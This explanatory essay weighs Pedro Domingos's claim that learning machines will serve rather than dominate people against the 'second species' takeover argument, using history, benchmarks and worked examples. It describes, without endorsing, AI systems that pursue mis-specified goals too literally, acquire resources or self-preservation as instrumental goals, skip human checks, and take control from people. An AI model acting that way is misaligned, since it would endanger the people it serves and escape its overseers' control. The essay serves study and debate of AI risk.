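# Would a powerful general learner come to dominate humanity, or speed up human progress?

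## The question and the ideas it depends on

In machine learning, people build programs that improve at a task through data or practice. People have argued since the nineteenth century about whether very capable machines would serve humanity or come to rule it. In 2018 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* that a "master algorithm", a single learning algorithm able to derive all the knowledge in data, would speed up human progress and would not bring "a new, dominant race of machines". Others fear that because humans rule other species through intelligence, more intelligent machines could come to rule humans.

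### How a program learns

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. A learning program also needs an objective (the measure of success that training is meant to increase), adjustable numbers called weights, and a rule for changing the weights after each attempt.

Suppose an email filter counts two words, "free" and "meeting". It multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results, and marks the message as junk if the total is above zero. Both weights start at zero. The objective is the number of messages the filter sorts correctly. The rule for adjustment is to add each word's count to its weight after the filter lets junk through, and to subtract it after the filter flags a wanted message.

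The first message is an advertisement that contains "free" twice. Its total is 0, so the filter wrongly lets it through, and the weights become 2 for "free" and 0 for "meeting". The second message is a colleague's "Are you free for a meeting?" Its total is 2, so the filter wrongly flags it, and the weights drop to 1 and −1. The filter now classifies both messages correctly, with totals of 2 for the advertisement and 0 for the colleague's note. Without a programmer writing the rule, the filter has come to treat "free" as a sign of junk unless "meeting" appears at least as often.

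"Are you free on Tuesday?" totals 1 and goes to the junk folder, a result no programmer wrote either. The filter has a perfect score on the messages it trained on, yet it still does something its owner would not want. More examples would fix this fault, but the gap between a system's score and its owner's wishes is a general problem.

This is essentially the method behind the electronic neuron that Frank Rosenblatt taught to recognise digits in the 1950s. In the same decade, as Domingos recounts in Scientific American, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that played against itself until it could beat some people. Samuel's program could learn only checkers. A general learner is a system that can learn many skills from data or experience without anyone redesigning it for each one. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A system can be one without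 being the other. For example, a general learner that only answers questions is hardly an agent, while a checkers program that plays a whole game is an agent with one skill.

People arguing about machine takeover often conflate being better at a task, acting without supervision, and holding power in society. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division but does nothing until somebody presses a key. A thermostat runs a building's heating all winter without supervision. A finance minister sets tax rates over the objections of economists who know more about taxation than she does. Only the minister has anything like dominance, the power to decide what happens in society even against the wishes of others. Great skill might lead to that kind of power, but that claim needs a separate argument.

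The question also depends on who would hold the power. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three camps. The first expects whichever state or company builds a superintelligent system first to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, assuming its operators keep the system under control. The second drops that assumption and expects humanity to lose control, and probably to die out or permanently lose its say. The third expects machines to take over much of human work without overturning the economy or ending civilisation, and Domingos is at the optimistic end of this camp. The camps overlap, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the first camp expects the people who own the machine to dominate, which is a different danger from the one Domingos denied.

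### Early versions of both answers

Samuel Butler put the fear into Darwin's terms four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, he wrote under a pen name that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and the machines would treat him well because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them. Butler's machines take over without a revolt, as more people each day spend their working lives tending them, until nobody can go back. He called for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this proved impossible, the servitude had already begun. The tone is satirical (he regretted that a "fertile union between two steam engines" seemed remote), but he describes a serious mechanism, in which machines gain power because people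 depend on them, without having to seek it. The letter became a chapter of Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, had *Erewhon* in mind when he took up the subject in 1951. He began with the question of whether people control what machines do. Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing accepted that a machine does only what people order, but denied that people must therefore know what they are ordering. A gardener can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. The email filter is a small example of this.

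Turing also said that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. He mentioned one safeguard, "turning off the power at strategic moments", but remarked that even then people would feel humbled as a species. He put the danger within the next thousand years. In a second talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he offered no such reassurance. He said that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. These are reasons to expect machines to think better, but he did not explain how better thinking would lead to control.

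The other tradition started with how a researcher spends the working day. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that he had logged his own hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding figures, converting them to a common measure and plotting graphs. He conceded that he was the only subject. He proposed that people and computers work as partners, like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work between decisions.

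Readers who cite Licklider for the hopeful side tend to overlook his qualifications. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and presented the partnership as an interim that might last ten years or five hundred. He and Turing agreed about the long run more than their reputations suggest. Licklider also saw that some automated systems of his day kept human operators mainly for jobs that engineers had failed to automate, so the operators helped the machines more than the machines helped them. He was thus already observing displacement in 1960, where people lose a task, an income or a decision to machines.

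Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set no such time limit on the arrangement. He defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example is an architect working at a screen with a computer called the "clerk". The architect has already thought of several layouts. He sketches an excavation into a hillside, sets the walls, and asks whether glare from the windows will dazzle drivers on the road above. The computer calculates that one window will, between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. This is augmentation, which means using a machine to help people achieve more while they still decide what is done.

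Engelbart wanted researchers to pursue the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and to use the added ability to make the next ones. Three years later, the statistician I. J. Good described a similar loop without people, in which machines design better machines. Engelbart's example is reassuring because the architect's computer clerk calculates and displays but never proposes a better building.

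### How people built general learners

Domingos expected the master algorithm to come from uniting five families of methods: evolutionary, neural, analogical, symbolic and Bayesian. He thought neural networks were good at perception but poor at common sense and reasoning. Today's general learners nevertheless came mainly from neural networks, after engineers made them much larger.

A neural network is built from simple units rather like the email filter, but with billions of weights or more instead of two. Engineers first train it on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If the network gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, the penalty is −ln *p*, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the penalty, then moves it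 a small step that way. Predicting novels, physics papers and computer code takes many skills, and training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty. Amadori and colleagues date the turning point to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed how much scale alone could achieve.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and its prediction serves as the score. OpenAI used this method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly, so training rewards attempts that end in a correct one. This produced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Developers turn such a model into an agent by wrapping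 it in software, called a harness, that lets it take actions, read the results and choose the next step.

Engineers write a score, and training finds weights that do well on it. No one writes a goal into the weights, and the trained system may do well on the score without having the goal the engineers had in mind, as the message about Tuesday showed.

### How general they are in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the most direct test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed it to find out whether agents can adapt on the fly to unfamiliar interactive environments, which are two-dimensional puzzle games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the cost per task beside the score. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that the best AI score was under 1 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. On 3 September, Greg Kamradt reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*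 that OpenAI's new model had reached 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000.

The same model also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the "Provider Adapter", according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The size of the gap is less surprising given that a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it plays, so it has to keep whatever it learns about a new game in its notes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when researchers let it retain its previous reasoning and compact older material. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but a person who couldn't remember the last ten minutes would also do badly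 at puzzle games.

An employer can learn little from either figure. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work tasks. That leaves it unclear whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence, which is based on economically valuable work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to work. It estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent completes half the time. This was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks cannot give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so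 the seven months that Amadori and colleagues quote is out of date. These are mostly software tasks, though, and the agent fails half the time at the stated length, so a 16-hour result does not mean it can safely be left alone for two working days.

Rankings from November 2026 are newer but harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon was first in the last full week of November with 1527 points and Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1502, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The site cautions that the votes measure preference, not absolute ability. By the usual formula for such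 ratings, the 25-point gap means Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 54% of direct votes against Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was first on Arena's separate list for front-end programming.

These systems are general learners by any reasonable definition, but they are far from an algorithm that extracts everything data contain. Nearly all of this evidence is about getting better at tasks. METR's work provides a little evidence about acting without supervision, and none of these benchmarks measures power.

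### Four questions to put to a case

Higher scores might not settle the dispute anyway. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will develop and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. But if the disagreement is largely about causes, particular cases should help, because we can see in them who or what caused the result.

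The answer depends mostly on who set the goal, who chose the means, who could check the result, and who could stop the system.

Engelbart's architect mostly sets the goal, chooses the means, checks the work and can stop it, though he leaves the calculations to the clerk. The owner of the email filter set the objective, training determined the means, and the owner can look in the junk folder and switch the filter off. With an agent on a long software task, a person sets the goal and the system chooses nearly all the means. A specialist may need days to check the work, and the power to stop the agent is little use if nobody notices that something has gone wrong. Butler's machine-tenders set every goal and chose every means themselves, but by the end they still could not stop.

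## Domingos's argument that learning machines will serve people

Domingos argues that learning machines will not rule people, because people set the machines' goals and check their results. People can therefore safely let the machines decide how to reach those goals. His argument begins with how machines learn and the single algorithm he expects researchers to find.

### Five kinds of learning

Each of Domingos's five families of methods takes its inspiration from a different field.

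An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate designs, scores them, and mixes and mutates the best to make the next generation. Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab breeds robots this way. Domingos writes in Scientific American that the first robots can barely move, but thousands of generations later the process produces robot spiders and dragonflies. A neural network instead adjusts the weights on its connections, as the email filter did. *Pedro Domingos’s The Master Algorithm* (Collins, 2017), a review of Domingos's 2015 book, contrasts the two methods. A network starts with a structure that its designers chose and improves one hypothesis in small steps. An evolutionary method keeps many hypotheses in competition and can also change the structure, but it produces many useless offspring.

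Analogical methods treat a new case like the old cases it resembles. The simplest, nearest neighbour, does nothing until a new case arrives, then finds the most similar case in memory and copies its label.

Symbolic learners run deduction backwards. In deduction, "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal" together imply that Socrates is mortal. A symbolic learner starts with the facts that Socrates is human and that he is mortal, looks for the rule that would connect them, and tests that rule on the other humans in the data. Eve, a robot at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used this approach to find a potential malaria drug, running its own laboratory experiments and revising its hypotheses after each round.

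Bayesian learners give every hypothesis a starting probability and revise it as data come in. Suppose a program gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of having flu, and 90 per cent of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 30 per cent of those without it. If the patient has a fever, the chance of flu rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43 per cent. To make a prediction, the program averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability.

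The table shows the strengths and weaknesses that Domingos listed in 2018 alongside the problem he matched to each family in the lecture slides *Machine Learning and Intelligence*.

| Family | Problem it addresses | Good at | Bad at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Discovering structure | Harder problems than neural networks can solve | Finishing quickly |
| Neural | Working out which weights caused an error | Vision and speech | Common sense and reasoning |
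| Analogical | Judging similarity | Learning from a few examples | Coping with many details about each example |
| Symbolic | Combining pieces of knowledge | Common sense and reasoning | Vision and speech |
| Bayesian | Handling uncertainty | Small amounts of data | Large amounts of data, where the cost can be prohibitive |

The neural row has aged badly, since today's reasoning models are neural networks.

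### One algorithm out of five

Domingos thinks a complete learner has to solve all five problems, and that each family solves only its own. He compares this to physics, where quantum mechanics works for the very small and general relativity for the very large, and physicists still have to reconcile them. In an interview with Worrall (2015), *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, he said that a master algorithm would discover Newton's law of gravity from data about planets and inclined planes, and would learn to diagnose and cure cancer from a large enough database of patients. He said that somebody might find it tomorrow, or it might take hundreds of years.

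Domingos's slides give a recipe for a general learner that stores what it knows in a probabilistic logic such as Markov logic, in which every rule has a weight. A single exception would refute a rule in ordinary logic, but in Markov logic it only makes a state of the world less likely. The probability of a state *x* is proportional to exp(Σ *wᵢnᵢ*(*x*)), where *wᵢ* is the weight of rule *i* and *nᵢ*(*x*) is the number of cases in which that rule holds. If "friends of smokers smoke" has a weight of 1.1, each extra exception makes a state about a third as probable, because e to the power 1.1 is about 3. An evolutionary method generates new rules, backpropagation from neural networks tunes their weights, and Bayesian probability scores the result. Analogical learning has no obvious place in this recipe.

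Domingos's book draws on neuroscience, evolution, physics, statistics and computer science to argue that a single master algorithm exists. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015). He admired the chapters that survey the five families but found the case for the master algorithm incoherent, because the arguments use words like "single", "universal" and "data" in different senses. For instance, Domingos appeals to the uniform structure of the brain's cortex, but later considers a master algorithm that runs several very different algorithms and combines their votes. Davis points out that a uniform cortex is, if anything, evidence against that design.

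Domingos also appeals to NP-complete problems, a large class that includes many timetabling problems. A computer can translate any of these problems into any other, so in a sense they are all the same problem. Davis replies that this has not produced a common method in practice, since researchers probably use tens of thousands of different algorithms to solve them.

Collins mentions a further difficulty, which Domingos himself discusses in the book. A learner needs some assumptions before it can learn anything from data. For example, ten unseen yes-or-no cases have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and any prediction for one case is wrong in exactly half of them. The learner can beat guessing only by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others. A master algorithm could still exist for the world we live in, but it would need some assumptions as well as data.

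These objections matter more to computer science than to the question of whether machines will rule people, because a large neural network with many skills raises the same questions about control as an algorithm that unified all five families would.

### The seven premises

Domingos wrote a magazine essay and did not number his claims, but the argument comes down to these:

1. People set the goals, and learning changes only the means.
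2. The learning process discards solutions that fail, and people check the results and the constraints.
3. People project will and consciousness onto machines, but solving problems requires neither.
4. Technology extends the human body, as a dam extends the beaver.
5. People and machines will be good at different things for the foreseeable future, so work will change as it did when machines took over farming.
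6. Physical limits will eventually stop machines from improving themselves.
7. The main danger is that people will misuse the machines.

Domingos concludes that no dominant race of machines will arise and that human progress will speed up. The first conclusion depends mostly on premises 1, 2 and 3. Premise 6 also supports it by ruling out one route to dominance, a runaway in which machines build ever better machines. The second conclusion depends on premise 5 and on the claim that machine learning will make intelligence much cheaper, and so make more uses of it worthwhile. He expresses the same hope in *The Master Algorithm*, where he writes that a scientist with machine learning becomes "a superscientist".

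Premise 4 gives some support to both conclusions. Premise 6 counts against faster progress, since a limit on what machines can do also limits how much they can help. Premise 7 supports neither conclusion, though it shows what Domingos thinks we should worry about.

Either conclusion could be true without the other. Butler's machines rule people and look after them well, and such rulers might cure diseases faster than human scientists ever did. Perfectly obedient machines might speed up progress very little, for example if clinical trials limited the pace of medicine. So we can infer almost nothing from a machine's success in research about whether people will stay in charge.

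The two conclusions are in tension, however, because checking a machine's work takes time. Suppose it takes a quarter as long as doing the work by hand. People who check everything can then at most quadruple their output, however fast the machine is. To go faster they have to check less, and premise 2 becomes less true. Domingos doesn't discuss this trade-off, and it seems to me the most serious gap between his two conclusions.

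### Whether training passes on the goal

Domingos's example of a goal that people program is finding the shortest route from a hotel to the airport. A route finder contains that goal while it runs, comparing routes and dropping the longer ones, so premise 1 is true of it. A trained network has no such goal written into it, and many sets of weights can satisfy the same training objective.

Two email filters can have the same objective and a perfect training score, yet behave differently. The two-word filter finished training with weights of 1 for "free" and −1 for "meeting", but weights of 1 and −2 would also have sorted both training messages correctly. If a new message contains "free" twice and "meeting" once, the first filter gives it a total of 1 and junks it, while the second gives it 0 and delivers it. Domingos is right that the objective stays unchanged while the system learns, but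 it doesn't follow that the trained system has that objective as its own goal, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Domingos accepts that people can't control every detail of a learning system. In Strategic Study India's *The Programs That Become Programmers* (2015), he explains the appeal of machine learning by saying that "complete control over the details of the algorithm doesn't scale". Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to be disastrous, told Persuasion much the same thing as a warning. When an AI system threatens a reporter, he said, its makers can't find and correct a faulty line of code, because they grew the system rather than writing it. Domingos concludes that people should exercise control through goals, but Soares doubts that they can control the goals either.

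Collins is closer to Domingos here, and describes machine learning as people programming at a higher level. The comparison is useful but limited. A compiler translates high-level code into machine code that does the same thing, but training does not guarantee that a model will do what its programmers specified.

### The car that takes you too literally

Even if premise 1 is entirely true and the machine pursues exactly the goal that someone gave it, people are safe only if the goal as stated matches what they want. Domingos himself warns that AIs are liable to take instructions too literally, and advises readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. In that example, a person sets the goal and the car chooses only the means, but the passenger is still in danger because the instruction does not match what the passenger wants.

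The argument then depends mostly on premise 2, which contains two safeguards of unequal value. The learning process discards failures, but only failures to meet the stated goal, so a reckless drive that arrives on time counts as a success. The human check is the only independent safeguard. Domingos adds that people can impose constraints such as "obey the rules of the road", but people have to write those too, and a machine can follow a constraint as literally as a goal.

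A traveller can check a route on a map, but larger jobs are harder to check. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagined himself as a very capable system designing a nuclear reactor. He said that waiting for a slow human to answer each question would be so annoying that he would probably make many of the decisions himself. Domingos could fairly reply that Aguirre is projecting human impatience onto a machine. But the machine's owner may well be impatient, particularly if a competitor's machine runs without waiting for human answers.

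In a video interview quoted in *Roman Leventov's Shortform*, Domingos proposes to remedy literal-mindedness by having AIs spend half their time optimising their utility function (the measure by which they rank outcomes) and the other half learning what it ought to be. This is sensible advice, and Leventov, who criticises much else in the interview, agrees that it is roughly right. However, it gives up premise 1 as Domingos stated it in 2018, because a system that uses evidence to work out what people want is learning its goal as well as its means, and it can get the goal wrong.

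This shows that "people set the goals" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, though it does not mean a machine would seize power. An over-literal car endangers its passenger and other drivers, but that is far from dominance. Domingos also does not say who could stop a system after a check has failed.

### Hands, dams and cuckoos

Premise 3 is a good reply to films in which a robot becomes conscious and resents its makers. Domingos defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and a chess program can trap a queen without wanting anything or being aware of the board. But a program without a will might also acquire money, computing power or influence if these helped with its task. The absence of a will therefore removes one reason to expect machines to rule, but others remain.

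He then says that an AI is no more likely to turn against us than your hand is to slap you. But your nervous system controls your hand from moment to moment, and your hand doesn't choose how to carry out a plan. The systems Domingos describes have "a lot of flexibility" in how they reach a goal. The analogy assumes that people control such systems as securely as they control their hands, which is the question at issue.

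Domingos takes the beaver example from Richard Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype*, in which Dawkins argues that genes have effects beyond the animal's body. A dam counts as part of the beaver in this sense because genes for building good dams spread by helping beavers survive. Domingos calls technology the extended phenotype of humans.

But he mentions cuckoo eggs in the same sentence as beaver dams. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the other bird raises the chick at the expense of its own young. The egg is also an extended phenotype, but one that exploits another animal's behaviour. So even if every machine is an extension of somebody, it may serve one person at another's expense. A dam is also a poor model for a machine that learns, since a dam doesn't look for new ways to hold back water. The analogy may help people who already think of AI as a tool explain their view,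 but it gives doubters no reason to adopt it.

### Which people the machines would serve

Domingos accepts that some people could use machines against others. In a 2018 interview, Channel NewsAsia's *A world ruled by robots?*, he said that AI gives power to whoever has it, called it "an amazing tool" for an authoritarian regime, and argued that everyone should have it. Three years earlier, he had told Worrall that machine learning could help create a surveillance state, and that citizens could defend themselves with their own algorithms.

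Much then depends on who gets the master algorithm. According to strategy+business' *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, another review with reservations about the book's "utopian overtones", Domingos imagines that its discoverer would release it as open-source software. If a government or company kept it instead, a few people could dominate everyone else even if premises 1 to 4 all held, because the machines would be faithfully serving their owners.

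Collins raises a related problem that can arise without anyone intending harm. He says the beginning and end of the book come close to "techno-Panglossianism", after the Voltaire character who believes that everything is for the best. Domingos predicts fewer and smaller stock market crashes, better jobs and a better democracy. Collins objects that Domingos gives little thought to what happens when people's algorithms have different objectives and data, and interact at high speed. Two trading programs can each follow their owner's instructions and together cause a crash that neither owner wanted. Checking each program on its own wouldn't necessarily reveal the danger.

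Premise 5 is hard to reconcile with the master algorithm. Domingos told Worrall that jobs which need common sense are hard to automate, but common sense is one of the things that present learners lack and the master algorithm is supposed to supply. In a 2017 interview with Gigaom, he said that AI had come a thousand miles and had a million more to go, which would explain why people and machines should differ for a long time. But that forecast covers only the period before anyone finds the algorithm, and leaves open what work would look like afterwards.

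Davis noticed the problem in a scene from the book where a company's software interviews a detailed computer model of each job applicant. He asked why the company wouldn't just hire the model, which presumably does the same things thousands of times faster. Davis agreed with Domingos that computers would not develop goals of their own and exterminate or enslave us. His objection was that machines could displace people even if every machine does what it is told.

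Domingos's summary of the danger at the end of the Channel NewsAsia interview goes further than premise 7. He joked that people worry about computers becoming too smart and taking over the world, when the real problem is that computers are too stupid and have already taken it over. He meant that people hand important decisions to systems that lack common sense. This danger, which Butler would have recognised, requires neither a malicious user nor a machine with a will.

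### Domingos's views since 2023

Domingos appears not to have changed his mind. In TRT World's *Pedro Domingos is the AI expert urging us to calm down*, he answered Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who had told the same programme that AI might doom humanity within a year. Domingos said that AI is a tool that enhances human abilities and not a threat to our existence.

He has also kept to his view of the technology. In *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It*, Domingos and Casado (2024) discussed whether the field was right to build ever more expensive models. In Eye on AI's *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?* (2025), he argued that deep learning alone would not produce artificial general intelligence and that researchers still had to unify the five families. In defence of that view, he can point out that developers now combine neural networks with symbolic tools such as calculators, code interpreters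 and proof checkers, but this is a looser arrangement than the single algorithm he had in mind.

His most substantial recent work is technical. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposes a programming language in which logical rules and neural networks are the same kind of equation. Take the rule that *x* is *z*'s aunt if *x* is the sister of some *y* who is *z*'s parent. We can write the facts about sisters as a table S, with a 1 in row *x* and column *y* if *x* is *y*'s sister and a 0 otherwise, and the facts about parents as a similar table P. The rule then becomes

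A(*x*, *z*) = H(Σ S(*x*, *y*) × P(*y*, *z*)),

where the sum runs over every possible *y*, and H turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 alone. If Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Cy's parent, the term for Bob is 1 × 1, so the equation makes Ann Cy's aunt.

A layer of a neural network has the same form, except that the numbers needn't be 0 or 1. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. Domingos shows that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, can be written in about a dozen such equations. Because every statement has this form, the language can also automatically calculate how to adjust each table to reduce an error, so a program can learn its rules from data.

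Domingos is most interested in what happens between the two extremes. A program can represent objects as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar objects, and apply its conclusions about one object to others like it. A setting he calls temperature controls how freely it does this. At zero, he says, the program only deduces what follows from its facts and rules, and does not hallucinate as language models do. At higher settings, it reasons increasingly by analogy. Users can also extract and inspect the intermediate conclusions at any point.

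The paper covers neural, symbolic, analogical and probabilistic methods but has no section on evolutionary learning, so the unification is still incomplete. It presents a design with worked equations and does not compare it with existing systems on real tasks. Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, have since built an implementation and tested it on data that include biblical family trees and facts about countries. They thank Domingos for his encouragement and feedback, so their test is not wholly independent.

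*Tensor Logic* bears on premise 2 because Domingos recommends the language it describes partly as a cure for the "opacity" of language models. If the most capable systems are opaque, they are harder to check than he suggested in 2018, when he wrote that humans get to check what machines produce. A language that exposed every step would help, although a valid deduction from a badly learned rule is still wrong. For now, developers build the leading systems without it.

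### Other routes to the same conclusion

LeCun also expects machines to remain subservient, but he makes a more limited claim. He argues that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species and has no necessary connection with intelligence. In the design he favours, a system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those that best meet its objectives. Engineers fix some of these objectives, including guardrails, so that learning cannot alter them. Domingos treats obedience as something goal-directed programs already have, whereas LeCun thinks engineers can design it in, which implies that they could also fail to. Leventov objects that even LeCun's design would develop instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying in operation, which are useful for almost any purpose. He adds that a system that does better when it can predict events might push people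 into more predictable lives. He presents no experiment to support either claim.

Others reject the alarm without thinking of AI as an extension of the hand. In Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel complains that the classic arguments for catastrophe rely on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. His criticism gives reason to doubt those arguments but doesn't show that machines will be safe. He finds some newer arguments plausible, though fragile and hard to evaluate. Chirag Shah, who works at Domingos's own university, calls human extinction by AI "a very far-fetched scenario" in FOX 13 Seattle's *UW professor says real risk of artificial intelligence may already be here*. But he says that people cannot completely predict or control AI agents, so he shares Domingos's conclusion while doubting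 premise 2. By his rough estimate, an agent does the right thing 95 per cent of the time, and nobody knows in advance when the other 5 per cent will come. If failures were independent, an agent would get through twenty actions without a failure only about 36 per cent of the time.

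## The argument that more intelligent machines would rule as humans do

Domingos reasons from how people build and use machines. Many who disagree with him start by comparing people with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mainly on what people do about forests and hunting. The obvious explanation is that people are cleverer, which suggests that people should hesitate before building something cleverer than themselves.

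Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Butterick quotes in *Domination*, an essay on AI risk, Russell writes that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

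In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo stated this second species argument more carefully. He expected AIs to become more capable than people at the kinds of work that keep people in control. If the AIs don't want to obey, he argued, people could become the second most powerful "species" on the planet and lose the ability to build a future worth having. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk), a wiki page that collects versions of the argument, also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He likes the argument as an intuition and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the danger, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic".

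Ngo's version improves on the bare comparison with gorillas because it is conditional. Gorillas lost control to a species that had its own uses for their land, and the argument still needs an explanation of why machines would have their own uses for our land.

Some writers have taken the comparison further. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks such a system would be a second species, and later a "replacement species". AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) compares AGI to the cane toad, the zebra mussel and the kudzu vine, which spread out of control after reaching places with few defences against them.

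Kudzu has no intelligence, which makes it an odd example for an argument about intelligence. An invasive species only has to gather resources, protect itself and multiply. Butterick goes further and expects that a machine able to dominate people would probably be "brutally stupid", something like an advertising network out of control.

### The claims the argument needs

To get from gorillas to machines that rule people, all of these have to be true:

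- Intelligence is what gives humans control over other species.
- Machines will surpass people at whatever maintains that control.
- Those machines will be agents with goals of their own.
- Their goals will conflict with ours.
- People will fail to prevent the machines from taking over.

Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the claims above it are true, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). At 50 per cent each, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. People who find every step fairly plausible can therefore still think the conclusion unlikely, though even 3 per cent would be alarming for a disaster of this size. Carlsmith has published a similar argument with six steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones.

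### Elephants, calculators and culture

AI Impacts offers an objection to the claim that intelligence gives control. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense, and calculators don't control anyone. Perhaps intelligence gives control only above some threshold, or only when it is of the right kind, but we can't tell from the gorilla comparison which kind that is.

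A stronger objection is that human power comes less from individual brains than from culture, meaning what people teach one another and store in books and tools. Humans rule gorillas through rifles, roads and land registries, most of which no living person invented, and through cooperation among many people who have never met. One person alone in a forest, without these, does not rule the gorillas. On this view, a machine could be cleverer than any human and still lack most of what makes humans powerful.

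However, machines might be better at culture too. AI Frontiers points out that once a model has learned a skill, its owner can copy the model onto as many computers as are available. A hospital can't do that with a surgeon. Today's models also learn from much of what humans have written down, so they don't have to start their culture from nothing. The objection therefore shifts the worry from one brilliant machine to many machines working together. It also suggests a safeguard, because much of human culture depends on permission. A machine can't sign a contract or open a bank account with a firm that refuses to deal with machines.

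Others doubt that machines will surpass people in the way this argument requires. An article in Persuasion, replying to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence, argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement like beauty and that nobody can rank people and machines on a single scale. Passing the bar exam does not make a program fit to practise law. The article also argues that machines that improve themselves will not do so without limit, because nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off.

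The point about the bar exam is right, and it applies to most of the benchmarks that companies advertise. But Ngo's version requires machines to be better than people at particular things, such as strategy, persuasion and running large organisations, so it doesn't depend on a single scale. We can often see who is better at those things without measuring anyone's intelligence. Almost everyone agrees that improvement must level off somewhere, and Domingos makes the same point about physical limits. That would reassure us only if we had some reason to think the limit was close to human ability.

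### Why a harmless goal might lead to power

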